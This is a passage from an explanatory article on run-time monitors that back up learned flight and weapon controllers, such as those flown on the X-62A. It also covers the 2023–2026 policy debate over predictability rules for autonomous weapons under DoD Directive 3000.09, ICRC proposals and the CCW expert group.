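Those proofs depend on assumptions about the world. On ice, the same brakes might slow the vehicle by only 1 metre per second every second, and it would need about 54 metres to stop instead of 11.6. A monitor designed for dry roads would brake too late, and the vehicle would hit the wall. If designers assumed ice all the time, the vehicle would brake far too early on most days. A monitor can also fail together with the controller if they share a sensor. If both get the machine's position from one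 satellite receiver, a false signal will give both the wrong position.

Aircraft already use this arrangement. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated main flight controller and a simpler second one based on the control laws of the older 747. American F-16 fighters have a system that compares the aircraft's path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up, then gives control back. Here the pilot is the complex controller, and may have passed out or be concentrating on something else. The system has saved more than ten pilots.

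### The X-62A flights

The best-known flights of learned controllers in a full-sized fighter took place on the X-62A, an F-16 that the US Air Force had modified to imitate other aircraft. Beginning in December 2022, DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) and the Air Force Test Pilot School used it to flight-test programs that had learned air combat largely in simulation. In September 2023 the programs flew against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour.

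The X-62A's test system could disconnect an experimental controller that exceeded preset limits and return the aircraft to ordinary F-16 controls. Pilots on board could also switch the controller off, and DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights.

DARPA counted 21 test flights up to September 2023. Even if all of them had been dogfights and no pilot had intervened, the true intervention rate could still be as high as 13%. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the same period, so the flights tested a changing program. And if the pilots never needed the switch in a fight, the fights provided little evidence of how well a takeover would work.

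The flights show that engineers can test an opaque controller on a fast, dangerous task without first proving how it will behave. But they tested only flying. The aircraft fired no real weapons, and the programs didn't have to identify the enemy.

### Safe states for flying and for shooting

In collision avoidance, engineers can define safety with a few quantities that instruments measure, such as height, speed and distance. They also know that the backup should aim for level flight above the mountains, where the aircraft will stay safe for a while and the pilot will have time to work out what went wrong.

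For choosing a target, the equivalent condition would be something like "this is an enemy tank and its crew is not surrendering", which no instrument measures. To check it, a monitor would have to recognise tanks and interpret people's behaviour, the same hard problem that made the main software complex. Checking a target is therefore often about as hard as choosing it, whereas Sha's method relies on the check being much simpler than the task, as it is when sorting a list.

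Most weapons could hold their fire as a simple backup, but it is hard to know when to switch to it. If the monitor fails to detect a problem, the backup won't be activated. Holding fire also isn't always safe for a ship under attack, and a missile already in flight will still come down somewhere.

A monitor can still check the parts of a targeting decision that are easy to measure. It can block an attack if the weapon is outside its area, has run out of time or has used its allowance of attacks, or if the target is on a list of protected places. It could also require the target to have a certain speed or radar signal. Run-time assurance is therefore a good way to enforce limits on area, duration and number of attacks. It helps much less with protecting civilians and with restricting target types that depend on what an object means rather than how it moves.

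A drone with such a monitor might still strike an ambulance inside its permitted area, before its deadline, on its only attack. The operator would know the maximum number of wrong attacks possible and where they could happen. Whether that is enough is partly a legal and policy question.

### How much predictability the rules demand

The 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to complete their engagements within a time frame, a geographic area and other relevant constraints that match what their commanders and operators intend. If they can't, they must stop or get further instructions. The 2012 version, which CNAS quotes, mentioned only the time frame. The 2023 revision also requires controls that trained operators can readily understand and realistic tests against an enemy who adapts.

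Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive sets no maximum failure rate. It is also department policy, so a later secretary can rewrite it without approval from Congress or any other country.

The Red Cross would go further and ban some autonomous weapons. In 2021 it proposed prohibiting those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, whether because of their design or how they are used. It also proposed banning those that target people. For all other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits that closely match the five in the table.

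The proposed ban is about *effects*, so it is less sweeping than it may sound. On the more sensible reading, it would allow CAPTOR because users could bound the weapon's effects without knowing which submarine it would sink. It might allow a Harpy over an empty desert but not over a city. A broader reading would ban every weapon whose user may not know exactly what it will strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes this uncertainty as a general feature of autonomous weapons, so that reading would ban them all, including CAPTOR.

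Governments have discussed international rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the 2023 report by the treaty's group of government experts (GGE on LAWS) included limits on the types of target and on the duration and scope of operations. From 2024 to 2026, the group worked on elements of a possible instrument. Its draft *Rolling text* (2025) required users to adequately anticipate and control a weapon's effects, in part through limits on its use.

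Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that participants objected in January to the absence of language on predictability and reliability. By July, the draft required a weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable". It also prohibited the use of weapons whose effects in an attack nobody could anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires, a prohibition the ICRC called essential.

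In the United Nations' automatic transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair acknowledges that several delegations did not regard the new terms as agreed terms of humanitarian law. He tries to save the paragraph by explaining what each term requires. In another United Nations transcript, Singapore's delegate notes that the United Arab Emirates and others kept asking what standard of predictability and reliability a weapon would have to meet.

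They had a point, since "adequately" gives a designer no number to aim for. But a 1996 protocol to the same convention did set numerical limits for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. No more than 10% of the mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. A second mechanism must deactivate enough of the rest that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently, a second one that fails 1% of the time would meet this limit.

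That standard was possible because a self-destruct timer does one simple thing, and a manufacturer can test thousands of them. Governments could set similar numerical standards for an autonomous weapon's clock or geographic boundary. It would be much harder to agree on a standard for how often the weapon may attack the wrong target, because that error rate changes with the surroundings and what the enemy does.

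EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) dates the adoption of the final report to 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the meeting ended early the next morning, and that Russia, the United States and others had weakened widely supported provisions. The final version dropped the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and to design and development.

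| Text | What people must be able to foresee | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, as revised in 2023 | That the weapon works as expected in realistic tests and keeps to the intended time and area | Binds the Pentagon, which can change it |
| Red Cross proposal | The weapon's effects, well enough to understand and explain them | A proposal for a treaty |
| Geneva draft of July 2026 | Effects that users can anticipate and limit, from "adequately predictable and reliable" functions | Superseded |
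| Geneva report of September 2026 | The weapon's use and likely effects in different circumstances, which people must be able to understand | Not binding |

The bottom row follows the chair's summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting held the following week. The deletions may have removed less than they appear to. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, had argued that adequately understanding a system's effects depends on its predictability and reliability, among other things. If so, a government that takes the remaining requirement seriously will have to examine both anyway. But the deletions make it easier for a government to say, without examining either, that its experts understand the weapon well enough.

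The disagreement extends beyond diplomats. The Australian law professor Rain Liivoja observes in the abstract of a paper that national policies on military AI largely avoid the term "predictability" (Legal Theory Blog, *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026).

The experts did agree on which weapons they were talking about. In a United Nations transcript, the chair explains that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. It covers a weapon that searches for a class of targets and decides which ones to attack, but not one that attacks a specific group its users have picked out, such as a particular formation of vehicles. Under this description, the amount of searching matters more than the sophistication of the software. A CBU-105 dropped on a column that a pilot has identified would seem to fall outside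 it, while LOCAAS would fall inside.

### The November 2026 conference

The member states met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of such negotiations. By the middle of the conference, the figure had reached 98, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

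This was a large majority, but the convention works by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. Several formal meetings were also cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. The delegates reached a compromise after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

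The compromise requires the expert group to produce an instrument within two years, which goes further than another round of open-ended discussion. Anews reports that the group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. The result could still be a voluntary declaration.

### Binding limits or existing law

Both sides agree that humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons. It prohibits indiscriminate attacks and requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take precautions to protect civilians. The two sides disagree about whether these general duties are enough.

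Russia told the September preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions. It considers human control important but wants each state to decide how to exercise it, and it expects autonomous weapons to bring significant advantages in complying with the law. Türkiye said the expert group's work should not become the basis of a binding instrument. It also did not want the references to control and human judgment to be read as requiring constant direct control over a weapon at every phase of its use.

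The United States was less blunt in September. Its delegate praised what the group had agreed on human judgment and control, but wanted more time to work out how existing rules apply and suggested that states voluntarily exchange information about their practice. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* covers an earlier session, where the United States argued that humanitarian law doesn't itself require human control. Britain agreed, but said armies can't comply with the law without human control. India warned against stigmatising a technology that is still changing quickly.

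The strongest argument against restrictions is that they could lead to more deaths if the weapons turn out to be more accurate than people. CNAS cites an analysis of the war in Afghanistan in which mistaken identity accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused, and people made most of those mistakes. Better software might have prevented some of them. However, this is a better argument for using software to help identify targets than for letting a weapon search by itself.

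Supporters of a treaty want a common limit that is clear to every army. Austria's delegate warned that without one, states would develop many national interpretations that could undermine the law. The delegate added that another mandate only to deliberate would not settle the points on which the experts were stuck. South Africa also called for a mandate to negotiate, after more than a decade of talks. Three campaign groups argue in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that countries should agree on rules before these weapons become entrenched in military practice.

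The two sides are closer on unpredictable weapons than their speeches suggest. The ICRC itself describes the July draft's provisions on anticipating effects as a way to implement the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. A state that accepts that ban would give up little by accepting the provisions, except some freedom to interpret the ban.

The ICRC's other proposals would change existing law more. The law doesn't currently prohibit a weapon merely because it selects people as targets, and it allows attacks on a bus while soldiers are using it. The ICRC would rule out both for autonomous weapons by banning them from targeting people and limiting them to objects that are military by nature. The July draft left out these two limits, and the ICRC asked the experts to add them. They would improve predictability more than including the word "predictable" would, because an operator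 can check before launch whether a weapon's target library contains people or buses.

Other states would find limits on a weapon's targets and boundaries harder to check than limits on its hardware. Inspectors can count its warheads or measure its fuel tank, but its target library and boundaries can change with the next software update. Türkiye has insisted that nothing in the experts' report requires states to share source code or training data. France, which would accept a mandate to negotiate, listed limits on a system's ability to modify its own mission parameters among the issues missing from the report.
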